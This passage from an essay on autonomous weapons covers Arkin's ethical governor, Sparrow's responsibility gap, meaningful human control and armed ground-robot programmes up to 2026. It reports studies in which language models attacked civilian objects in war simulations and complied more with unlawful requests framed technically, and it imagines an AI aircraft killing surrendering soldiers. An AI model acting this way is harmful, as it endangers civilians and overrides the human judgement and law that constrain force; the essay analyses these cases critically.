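Arkin replies that the robots should be judged against soldiers, who also shoot civilians by mistake, rather than against perfection. He would also restrict the first such robots to narrow missions with few civilians nearby, such as clearing a building of snipers in a war between regular armies, and keep them out of counterinsurgency. This restriction considerably weakens Sharkey's objection, but it also weakens much of Arkin's original case, because the survey that supplied his evidence of human misconduct came from a counterinsurgency. Narrow missions also leave the problem of surrender unsolved, since soldiers surrender in every kind of war.

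### Can software judge proportionality?

Sharkey separates two problems that the word "proportionality" covers. The easier one is how to reduce civilian harm once somebody has decided to attack, for instance by choosing a smaller bomb or a different angle, and he accepts that software can help with this. The harder one is whether the expected military advantage justifies the expected civilian deaths. The two have no common unit, so in his view a person has to make that judgement and be accountable for it.

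The governor deals with the easier problem by searching over release positions. For the harder one, it uses the table of importance and damage levels, whose values the team described as purely hypothetical. At importance level 5, the table permits every level of collateral damage, whereas the law forbids excessive harm however valuable the target. Someone could add a limit, but choosing it would require the judgement that Sharkey says software cannot make.

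A defender of the governor can answer that a person does make the judgement, when assigning the importance level before the mission. Armies already use computer estimates of collateral damage and require senior approval above set limits. But a target's importance can change during the mission. A convoy carrying ammunition to a battle may be worth attacking at dawn and worth much less at noon, when the battle is over. The level set at dawn will be wrong by then unless somebody updates it, and a person who updates it for each target is close to being a human in the loop.

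A more modest design avoids the calculation by allowing the robot to attack only when it predicts no civilian harm. If the prediction is sound, proportionality raises no difficulty because there is no such harm to weigh. The army would have to forgo some lawful attacks, and the robot would still need to recognise every civilian nearby. I therefore think the objection to calculating proportionality is strong against a robot with broad permission to cause harm, but much weaker against one this restricted.

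### From the simulation to the field

In the simulation, the drone received correct identifications, the location of everything and exact danger radii for its weapons. The tests therefore showed that the program applied its rules correctly to accurate information. They did not measure how often it would permit an unlawful attack in the field, a number needed to test Arkin's hypothesis.

In the convoy scenario, position errors alone could cause the search to fail to protect the hospital. If the governor chose a release position that kept the hospital 20 metres outside the bomb's damage radius, a slightly wrong heading could produce a 35-metre error at two kilometres and put the hospital inside that radius. The prototype used a single estimate of harm for each position and made no allowance for such errors.

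An enemy would also adapt. Fighters could gather beside a hospital once they learned that the robot never fires near one, or wave a white cloth to make it stop. Soldiers face the same tricks, but they can become suspicious after the first time. The governor would apply the same rule until somebody changed it, and loosening the rule would endanger patients and people who really were surrendering.

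By 2013 Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they could be shown to comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do. He opposed a permanent ban because it would rule out a technology that might save civilian lives. Sharkey campaigns for a ban, partly because he doubts that the research will succeed and expects armies to use the weapons anyway. Both men opposed letting the robots of that time choose their own targets. They disagree about whether robots can meet that standard and about who could be trusted to judge that they had.

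### Testing language models on the law of war

Arkin's team had to write the rules by hand. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, so they can discuss the law of war without anyone programming its rules. Researchers have begun to test whether the models also follow that law.

Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises set in three regions of the world. The models chose military actions over several turns, and Drinkall counted how often they attacked civilian objects and estimated how many civilian casualties they would accept. All three attacked civilian objects, with Llama doing so about three and a half times per simulation on average and Gemini slightly less than once.

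The models also accepted more civilian harm in later turns than in earlier ones. This bears on Arkin's second reason, because a language model need not be frightened or angry for its restraint to weaken as a conflict goes on. The models worked from text, so poor camera images cannot explain their choices. The study did not put soldiers through the same crises, so it does not show whether people would have done better. Developers have also since released stronger models than these three.

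*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Gaitan and Coronado, 2025) tested whether eight language models would refuse requests that openly violated the law of war and explain why. Most refused, but the models were more likely to comply when a request used technical language or asked for computer code. Refusing an openly criminal request is also much easier than noticing that an ordinary-looking strike is unlawful.

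A governor like Arkin's could check a language model's proposals before any weapon fired. It would block a strike on a school if its data correctly identified the building, but would allow the strike if the data listed the school as a barracks.

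## Responsibility, dignity and human control

Arkin and Sharkey disagreed mainly about how often a robot would choose the wrong target. Other objections to autonomous weapons would apply even if robots made very few mistakes. If a robot killed the wrong person, there might be nobody to blame. Using robots to kill enemy soldiers might be an injustice to those soldiers even when the killing was lawful. Governments might also go to war more readily if they could send robots.

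### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, had the Army's Future Combat Systems in mind when he wrote the best-known version of the responsibility objection. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its sensors and software have worked properly, and it has registered that the soldiers are surrendering. It attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should face trial for the machine's attack, and argues as follows:

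1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

If steps 2 to 4 are right, no moral agent is responsible for the attack. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls this a responsibility gap.

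Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also makes the practical point that courts cannot punish war crimes if nobody can identify the criminals. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

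Programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but Sparrow thinks a machine could commit the crime even if they were not. They may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target. If it also learns from experience, its behaviour may come to depend on things they could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after growing up and leaving home.

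The obvious alternative is to hold the commander responsible, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons of 2007 but rejects it for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence that choice without determining it.

He rules out holding the machine responsible because responsibility implies that punishment would make sense, and punishment requires the ability to suffer. Engineers could dismantle a robot or cut its power, but this would not punish it unless it suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer save anyone from danger. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* questions this part of the argument, but the usual view is still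 that no existing machine is a fit subject for punishment.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real choices but do not understand them well enough to bear full responsibility. An army could make a rule that the commander always takes the blame, but in Sparrow's view that would satisfy the duty to the victims by punishing officers for something they did not control.

The scope of Sparrow's argument depends on what "autonomous" means. He has in mind a machine that forms and revises its own goals, but the usual definition also includes a turret that fires at anything matching a stored heat pattern. The turret's behaviour follows from its settings, so the artillery comparison fits it well. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against machines that did not exist in 2007, and weaker against most of the weapons that governments now discuss as autonomous weapons.

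Sparrow acknowledges that requiring a person to approve each shot would avoid the problem for a time. The manager of Future Combat Systems told him that a person would always give that approval. Sparrow doubts that the requirement would last, because enemies can jam the link to the operator and battles may become too fast for people. A similar problem can arise even with human approval, if the person relies on a computer that has misidentified the target.

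### Commanders, manufacturers and negligence

Military law already holds commanders responsible for some crimes by their subordinates. A commander who knew or should have known that a subordinate planned a crime is liable for failing to prevent it or to punish it afterwards. In a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the council's expert on unlawful killings, considered applying this doctrine to robots. He doubted that commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough for this to be fair. The doctrine also fits robots poorly because there is no guilty subordinate to punish.

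Heyns also considered lawsuits against manufacturers, which would not require proof of a crime. But courts had hardly tested product liability for robots, and victims would often have to sue in a foreign country without the money to do so. He suggested that armies could name the responsible person before each use, divide responsibility among several people, or record every lethal attack and review the footage.

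Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility among many people. An autonomous weapon might kill civilians because one office accepted a weak test, another shortened the training and a general sent the weapon to a crowded town. Each could be responsible for the part of the outcome they controlled. Sharing responsibility works less well if everyone's part is small and everyone followed the rules, because the shares may not add up to anything a court would punish.

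The most direct reply to Sparrow concerns negligence. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) accept that responsibility gaps exist in civilian life, citing the 1993 murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds whose parents, they assume, could not have foreseen it. But they deny that child soldiers create such a gap. They hold Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, responsible for the killings those children carried out, because he gave weapons to people who were not competent to use them. By the same reasoning, an officer who sends out an incompetent robot is responsible for its killings, however much the robot decides for itself.

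This defeats Sparrow's third premise whenever the commander knew, or should have known, that the robot was unfit for the task. Criminal courts may still find it hard to convict, since carelessness alone is usually not enough for a serious crime, which also requires knowledge or intention. Negligence cannot explain a civilian's death if the robot had passed demanding tests and was on a suitable mission. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for that death, but they think using the robot can still be permissible.

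### Tolerated risk

Simpson and Müller reason from ordinary engineering. Engineers build a bridge to survive a certain load, temperature range and earthquake strength. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame, because making it stronger would have used money better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

Someone can be responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. Suppose regulators accept that an anti-malarial drug will cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. The company knows this and may owe those patients compensation, but it does nothing wrong by selling a drug that is valuable overall. For an armed robot, regulators would set the permitted rate of wrongful attacks, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to keep to the conditions regulators assumed when they set it. Anyone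 who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths, but some civilians might still die even if everyone did their duty, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

The obvious objection is that people who cross a bridge accept a small risk for their own benefit, but civilians in an enemy country never agreed to the robot's use and seem to gain nothing from it. Simpson and Müller answer with imaginary policies for a population of 20 million. They take policies E and F from the philosopher James Lenman and add policy G.

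| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E but seems unfair, because it makes one million people five times less safe for the sake of everyone else. Policy G is unequal too, but it lowers the risk for everyone. Simpson and Müller argue that robots would resemble G if they endangered enemy civilians less than human soldiers would, because the risk would fall for the civilians and disappear for the army's own soldiers. The robots would be unacceptable if they protected soldiers by making the civilians less safe. The risk to civilians must also be as low as the technology allows.

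The second condition may be stricter than it looks, because it seems to require human approval whenever the mission allows time for it and a robot that waits for approval harms fewer civilians than one that does not.

Checking the first condition would take a lot of evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot wrongly attacks in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent, realistic encounters with no wrongful attacks. The result might no longer apply if the enemy then changed its clothing or tactics. Simpson and Müller thought some narrow uses could qualify, such as attacking tanks and artillery, which have distinctive heat and shape.

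Their argument does not satisfy Sparrow's first premise, that someone must be answerable for every unjust death the weapon typically causes. But an army can investigate such a death, compensate the family and withdraw the robot without finding a culprit. Those duties would address much of the concern for victims if someone outside the army could enforce them. I think the responsibility argument succeeds against machines whose behaviour nobody can predict well enough to test. Against a narrower, well-tested weapon, it supports strict rules about who must do what, but not a ban.

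### The dignity argument

Sparrow's example involves an unlawful killing, but some critics object to robots killing even lawful targets. Asaro (2012) argues in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* that individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that force morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case", not just in general when the robot sets out.

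In his United Nations report, Heyns argued that a person should make any decision to kill and bear the moral cost of each death, which a machine cannot do. If letting machines decide whom to kill is wrong in principle, no level of technical performance could justify it. Heyns also pointed out that courts around the world are reluctant to try people in their absence, because it matters that people face those who make grave decisions about them.

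He added that soldiers sometimes show mercy when the law would let them fire, such as by sparing an enemy who is washing or eating. A robot that met the legal minimum perfectly would shoot him. Engineers could program the robot not to attack anyone who is eating, but it would still be applying a general rule and would miss any reason for mercy that nobody had thought to write down.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make the related argument that no program can fully capture moral reasoning and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's, and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

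The main problem with the dignity argument is that armies already kill people without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew may shell a trench from 20 kilometres away without knowing who is in it, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's later work, concludes that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Simpson and Müller add that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. They expect people to get used to robots, as they got used to artillery.

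Mines are a poor example for defenders of autonomous weapons to cite, because a widely supported 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines. Heyns thought the ban rested partly on the idea that a machine should not have power over life and death. Artillery is a better example, since most people accept that armies may use it. A possible answer is Heyns's (2017) observation that the person who launched a traditional weapon still decided when to use force and against whom. The artillery crew does not know the soldiers in the trench, but someone has decided to attack that trench now. A robot that searches an area for two days may kill someone who was nowhere near it when a person made the last decision.

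This answer works, but it shifts the objection from the victim to how much the human decision settles in advance. A shell and a robot may be equally impersonal to the soldier who dies, and the law does not entitle him to have anyone think about him individually. The dignity argument is therefore more convincing as a demand that people decide about particular attacks than as a claim about what the victim suffers. Attacks can meet that demand to different degrees. A robot that searches one field for ten minutes is much closer to artillery fire than one that searches a district for a month.

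Sparrow later narrowed his position. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he defends the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some specific settings, then asks whether such weapons show proper respect for enemy soldiers.

### Would robots make war easier to start?

Governments usually hesitate before a war that may kill many of their own soldiers. Heyns warned in his United Nations report that robots could weaken this restraint. If none of a country's soldiers die, its public may pay less attention, and the decision to fight may become mainly a financial or diplomatic one. Supporters of unmanned weapons often compare them with a ground invasion, but Heyns replied that if the public would never support an invasion, the real alternative to sending robots may be not to fight at all.

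Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and do not try to answer it. It matters for their argument because they compare the risk to civilians during a war and leave open how many wars there will be. If robots cut civilian deaths per war by a third but the number of wars of similar size grew by more than half, total civilian deaths would still rise. Nobody knows how much robots would change either figure.

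The usual reply is that a state has a duty to protect the people it sends to fight. If a mission is justified and a robot can do it equally well, it seems wrong to send a soldier who may die. The threshold argument would also seem to count against body armour, field hospitals and precise missiles, since they all make war less dangerous for the side that has them. Heyns answered that reducing the danger is different from removing it altogether, because if one side risks nothing but money, the fighting looks more like one-sided killing than war.

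That answer applies to remotely controlled vehicles too, whose operators can sit far from the fighting. The duty to keep soldiers physically safe therefore gives no reason to prefer autonomy when teleoperation works. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues for autonomy even then, because remote operators can suffer psychological harm from killing and carry guilt if they kill wrongly. It concludes that a state should use autonomous weapons once they obey the law of war as well as remotely operated ones do on average.

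The point about psychological harm is good, but the point about guilt is weaker. If using the robot spares the operator guilt by shifting responsibility to someone else, that person now carries the burden. If nobody is then responsible, the supposed benefit is what Sparrow objects to.

The duty to protect soldiers also does not answer the threshold argument, because it concerns how to fight a war, not whether to start one. A government could fulfil it completely in a war it should never have begun. Soldiers, unlike robots, can refuse to fight in such a war. But a lower threshold is not always bad, since a government might use robots to stop a massacre when it would not have risked its own troops.

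Heyns also doubted that the state using robots would stay safe. An enemy with no soldiers to shoot at might attack that state's civilians, and other countries would eventually acquire robots too. These predictions are reasonable, but they depend on who the enemy is and are less certain than the claim that robots reduce a state's immediate losses in fighting.

### Meaningful human control

In 2013 the British group Article 36, named after the treaty article that obliges states to review whether new weapons would be lawful, proposed "meaningful human control" as the requirement that weapons should meet. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) dates the first discussion of fully autonomous weapons by states in an international forum to 30 May that year, when Heyns presented his report and called for a pause in development. The phrase "meaningful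 human control" caught on partly because it did not require agreement on a technical definition of autonomy, which also allowed diplomats to support it while disagreeing about what it meant.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control precisely. Having a person present is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a severe phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process through which people act, and from this they derive two conditions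 for meaningful human control.

*Tracking* requires the weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons, and to keep responding correctly if the facts change. A program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies illustrates how a system can fail to do this. It was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave correct answers on pictures like those it had learned from, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

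*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to drive carefully at the moment of the crash, but responsibility is traced back to the decision to drink.

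Neither condition guarantees good conduct. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to attack civilians, the weapon is under control and the commander is guilty. Unlike Asaro's account, this one does not require a person to approve every attack. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if they started attacks unsupervised in a complex environment.

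### A robot at the treeline

Suppose a lieutenant sends an armed ground robot to guard a treeline for two days. It is allowed to fire without human approval at enemy soldiers who come out of the trees. The lieutenant wants to stop an enemy advance without harming villagers who cut wood there, soldiers who surrender, or returning friendly patrols.

On the first morning the robot shoots an enemy soldier carrying a rifle. The lieutenant would have approved, but this does not show that the robot meets the tracking condition. It meets the condition only if it would also have held its fire against a villager with an axe, or against the soldier if he had dropped the rifle and raised his hands. If its software had learned to associate walking out of woods with being a soldier, it might have fired in all three cases, and the correct shot would have been luck.

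The lieutenant's reasons can also change while the treeline looks the same. Suppose a ceasefire begins at noon on the second day, but jamming keeps the order from reaching the robot. The next soldier it shoots looks like the first, and the software identifies him correctly, but nobody has a good reason to kill him any more. Engineers could reduce this problem by making the gun lock unless the lieutenant renews its permission every four hours. The robot could then fire for at most four hours after the ceasefire, but an enemy could disarm it by jamming the link for long enough.

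The lieutenant could also make the task easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes so that they never meet cyclists. At the treeline, soldiers could fence off the woods and warn the villagers, or set the robot to fire only at armoured vehicles. A robot limited to vehicles would not have to tell rifles from axes or recognise a man raising his hands, though the ceasefire would remain a problem.

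The tracing condition can fail even if everyone is honest. For example, the programmers might know that the software confuses axes with rifles at dusk, but assume that the army will decide when the robot is safe to use. The lieutenant might accept responsibility for the mission, but have seen the robot demonstrated only at midday. No one would then both understand the danger and feel responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call this a responsibility gap.

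The army could close the gap by giving the lieutenant the dusk test results, training on the robot's failures, and the authority to refuse to use it. Any officer who takes over on the second night would need the same preparation. A signed handover form would show whom to blame but would not help the new officer understand the robot.

Asaro would reject even this improved arrangement, because no human judges whether to kill each person who comes out of the trees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept it if the robot proved reliable enough in that place. The practical difference between their positions shrinks as each permission covers less time. If the lieutenant had to look at the treeline and renew the permission every minute, he or she would be close to approving each attack.

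## Armed prototypes in Russia, Europe and the United States, 2012 to 2026

The cancellations of 2011 left the US Army with no driverless combat vehicle in development, and for most of the next decade the new designs came from elsewhere. Russia built the Uran-9, a remotely operated vehicle the size of a small tank. The Estonian company Milrem Robotics built a small tracked carrier on which customers could mount weapons. The US Army tried again in 2019 with the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) and stopped work on it in 2025. Weak driving software held some of these vehicles back, as did radio links, breakdowns, price and the number of soldiers needed to run each robot.

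### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is fully teleoperated and carries a 30 mm cannon, machine guns and anti-tank missiles. According to *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018), the designers intended the vehicle to work up to three kilometres from its operator, or six for a team of vehicles.

Russia tested its Uran-9 armed ground robot in combat in Syria. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at the Russian Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* gives most of his figures, and a translation by btvtinfo (2019) also reports the missile and thermal-sight faults.

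| Feature | Finding in Syria |
|---|---|
| Control range | 300 to 500 metres on average among low buildings |
| Lost connections | 17 of up to one minute, two of up to an hour and a half |
| Sensor range | Detected and identified targets at no more than 2 km |
| Cannon | Six delays and one complete failure |
| Missiles | Eight faults in the launch circuits |
| Thermal sight | Two failures |
| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs |

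The vehicle therefore lost between 83 and 90 percent of its intended control range. Buildings alone could explain this loss. In the open, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a signal is 36 times stronger at 500 metres than at three kilometres, and 100 times stronger at 300 metres. If a link only just works at three kilometres in the open, walls that cut the signal to between 1/36 and 1/100 of its normal strength would reduce the range to the 300 to 500 metres that Anisimov reported. Jamming would have a similar effect.

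A short control range largely defeats the purpose of a remotely operated vehicle. If the Uran-9 met an enemy 100 metres ahead in a street, its operators would be at most 600 metres from that enemy, well within reach of machine guns and mortars. Losing the connection was also dangerous. A vehicle moving at 10 km/h covers 167 metres in a minute, so when the link fails it must either stop and become an easy target or continue with nobody steering. The Pentagon's test office had raised this problem in 2004. None of the accounts gives the number of hours the Uran-9 operated, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from its 19 interruptions.

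The cannon could fire only when the vehicle stood still because the weapons and sights were not stabilised to stay on target as the hull pitched. Without stabilisation, a one-degree pitch moves the point of aim by about 17 metres at a range of one kilometre. Bendett pointed out a sign of the problem in an earlier publicity video, which showed the machine guns firing on the move but the cannon firing only at a halt.

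The operators' gun-sight screens were also monochrome and low-resolution, according to btvtinfo. That would make it harder to tell a fighter from a civilian, even with a person approving every shot. Anisimov thought operators far from the fighting might struggle to understand what was happening around the vehicle and respond in time. He listed telling friend from foe as an unsolved problem for such robots everywhere.

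He concluded that combat robots would not be effective in battle for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he recommended using them mainly against fixed, fortified positions, preferably once, alongside other troops and with repair crews nearby. His forecast covered robots in general, but the evidence came from one immature design. The fault list is more credible than most reports on new weapons because it came from the ministry that was buying the vehicle.

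Anisimov wanted secure radio links and navigation that would work without satellites. Better autonomous driving would make a lost connection less harmful, because the vehicle could drive itself to cover or back to its operators. But a person still could not approve a shot while the link was down, which is one reason Sparrow doubted that armies would keep requiring approval.

### Milrem's THeMIS and Type-X

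Milrem sold the THeMIS, first shown in 2015, as a vehicle that buyers could equip as they chose. It is about 2.4 metres long and 2 metres wide and weighs about 1.6 tonnes. A flat deck between its two track units can carry cargo, a stretcher or a remote weapon station. Other manufacturers supply the weapons, which include machine guns, grenade launchers and anti-tank missiles.

The Type-X, announced in 2020, is much closer to the Uran-9 in size and armament. It weighs about 12 tonnes, is about six metres long, and can carry a remotely operated turret with a cannon of up to 50 mm. Milrem advertised automatic driving functions for it: following a leader, driving between waypoints and detecting obstacles. It has offered similar functions on the THeMIS. None of these functions finds targets or fires weapons.

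Separating the vehicle from the weapon has a commercial advantage, because an army can buy the carrier for supply work and decide later whether to arm it. Estonian soldiers took an unarmed THeMIS to Mali in 2019, and Ukraine later used the vehicle too. The case for buying the Type-X is weaker, since a 12-tonne vehicle built around a turret is of little use without one. Milrem's specifications are a manufacturer's claims, and a buyer cannot learn from them how often the link will fail or the tracks will break.

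### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The US Army wanted the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) to scout ahead of crewed vehicles, escort them and guard their flanks. *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the three classes of RCV in the Army's January 2019 plan.

| Class | Weight | Transport | Weapons | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 10 tons | One by helicopter | Self-defence systems, anti-tank missiles or recoilless weapons | Expendable |
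| Medium | 10 to 20 tons | One in a C-130 aircraft | Enough to defeat light to medium armour | Better than the light class |
| Heavy | 20 to 30 tons | Two in a C-17 aircraft | Enough to defeat all known enemy armour | As good as a crewed vehicle |

The classes reflect a trade-off that driving software cannot remove. Armour helps a robot survive but makes it heavier and more expensive, and an expensive robot needs more armour because the army cannot afford to lose it.

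In January 2020 the US Army announced that it would order four light prototypes from QinetiQ and four medium ones from Textron. Before these were ready, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, practised with converted armoured personnel carriers. Defense Daily's *Army Wrapping Up First Robotic Combat Vehicle Experiment* reported that officials were pleased with the software and connectivity, and the general in charge, Ross Coffman, called the experiment a complete success. They were judging their own programme, which at that stage was meant to gather data for the requirements.

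At Fort Carson, four soldiers in the back of a modified Bradley infantry vehicle controlled two robots, while two more drove the Bradley and operated its gun. Together, the three vehicles needed six soldiers instead of the nine who would crew three ordinary Bradleys. But all six rode in one vehicle, so a single hit could have put all three vehicles out of action. The Army hoped that better navigation and AI would eventually let one operator control several robots.

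A medium prototype fired live rounds at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in June 2021, according to Janes' *US Army 'defers' Robotic Combat Vehicle-Medium fleet development*. Soldiers experimented with light prototypes at the National Training Center in California from July to September 2023. In August 2023 the Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, said the service would concentrate on the light vehicle and defer the medium one. By March 2024 the Army had replaced all three classes with a single chassis that borrowed features from the medium design.

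McQ, Textron, General Dynamics and Oshkosh competed to build the U.S. Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle. According to the Army's *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*, the winner would deliver up to nine complete prototypes in fiscal year 2026. The Army planned to decide on production in 2027 and equip the first unit in 2028.

Software development was behind this schedule. After an off-road test in June 2024, an official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy", according to the Congressional Research Service. The Army's own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, also had problems. Even optimistic leaders conceded that soldiers could use the early robots only for limited missions.

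Manufacturers complained instead that the Army was buying the chassis, weapons, radios and software separately, and that they could not see how it would choose the parts or who would make them work together. The Army replied that it was spreading its risk by avoiding a single supplier. That is sensible, but it leaves the Army responsible for combining the parts. Even a robot with a good chassis would share the Uran-9's main fault if its radio were poor.

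### The 2025 cancellation

On 1 May 2025 the Army's leaders announced in a letter a reorganisation that would end programmes delivering outdated, late or overpriced equipment. The letter did not mention the RCV, but a two-star general told his staff by email that the Army would cancel the planned RCV award, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*.

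According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Army explained that it still needed robotic combat vehicles but did not want to commit to one vendor and "pay almost $3 million per copy". It preferred a consortium in which some firms would supply vehicles and others the best software. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the Army was changing to a cheaper approach, not giving up on such vehicles altogether.

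A Senate proposal implies a similar price, about $3.2 million per vehicle. Minadeo (2025), in *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year*, reported that the Armed Services Committee had set aside $19 million for six vehicles to preserve the programme's progress on autonomy.

The light class was meant to be expendable, but at $3 million the robot was hard to treat that way. On 15 August 2025 the Army asked industry about a successor based on commercial vehicles, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* gives a ceiling of $650,000 per vehicle. IDGA organises defence conferences, so its figure is weaker evidence than an Army document would be.

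If the ceiling is right, the Army could buy four or five of the new robots for the price of one RCV. The RCV would have had to survive about 4.6 times as many missions to cost the same per mission. Better armour might achieve that against rifle fire and shell fragments, but probably not against anti-tank missiles, which can destroy far heavier vehicles. This calculation leaves out the operators. Five robots that each need two soldiers require ten people, so better autonomy becomes more valuable when the Army buys in quantity.

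### What the Army and Marine Corps have bought since

The US Army had planned to choose a vehicle and then add autonomy to it, but now wanted autonomy that would work on many vehicles, according to Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*. It awarded Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI agreements worth about $15.5 million in total, according to Military Embedded Systems. Each firm was to fit its driving software to the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light truck the Army was already buying in large numbers, for demonstrations planned for May 2026.

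Most of the robots the U.S. Army has sought in 2026 are for supply and engineering. It named six firms to develop robots that would carry supplies to frontline infantry. In July it picked five firms for Project Sustainment, which covers medium-sized supply robots, and four for a programme to clear paths through minefields and obstacles. Four of these nine firms were also among the six. Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026) reports that a unit will assess the breaching robots early in 2027, before the Army decides on production. The Army had also planned for the MULE to clear mines, among other jobs.

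The armed robots the Army has tried are much smaller than the RCV. Textron's RCV contender, the Ripsaw M3, weighs 8 tons. Small Wars Journal's *Army looks to small UGVs as Ukraine war reshapes battlefield robotics* (2026) describes the Fenris, which the Army has used since September 2024. It weighs 700 or 1,500 pounds, depending on the version, can carry a turret, and can drive itself or take remote commands. Its maker, a company with 12 employees, says it is cheap enough to lose but will not disclose the price. In 2024 the Army also awarded HDT Global $11.6 million for the Hunter WOLF, a carrier weighing up to 3,600 pounds.

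Large ground robots have found few buyers. Manufacturers showed several at the Association of the United States Army's annual exhibition in Washington, but Shephard Media's *AUSA 2026* (2026) identified a limited number of concrete opportunities, the largest of which was Project Sustainment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2026 reviews no Army ground robot programme, though it covers only selected large programmes.

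The Marine Corps, which had worked with the Army on the light RCV, had more success with a narrower design. Its ROGUE-Fires vehicle is a Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a type already in service, with the cab removed and a launcher for two anti-ship missiles in its place. Marines drive it remotely or have it follow a crewed vehicle. A Hawaii-based regiment began receiving the system in late 2024 and took it to the northern Philippines for an exercise in 2025. ROGUE-Fires avoids several of the RCV's problems because it fires from far behind any ground fighting, can use roads, and does not have to find its own targets.

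The U.S. Army may also use unarmed robots to direct attacks. Its *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a February briefing by the office that develops its robots, describes ground and air robots that detect and identify targets and send the data to the artillery's fire-control network. Guns or loitering munitions, which are drones that wait over an area and then dive onto a target, would then attack immediately. The briefing assigns a team to "automated call-for-fire" but does not specify who approves the request. A robot in this role needs no gun or armour, but it depends on its radio even more than the Uran-9 did. The office lists power, radio spectrum, bandwidth, cyber security and electronic warfare as its technical challenges.

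## Driving off road without maps or GPS, 2021 to 2026

DARPA started a programme called Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) in 2021 and was winding it up by January 2026. DARPA wanted vehicles that could cross open country quickly without a marked route, an ability the desert races had not tested. Overland AI, one of the three firms the Army chose to fit driving software to its light trucks, grew out of RACER.

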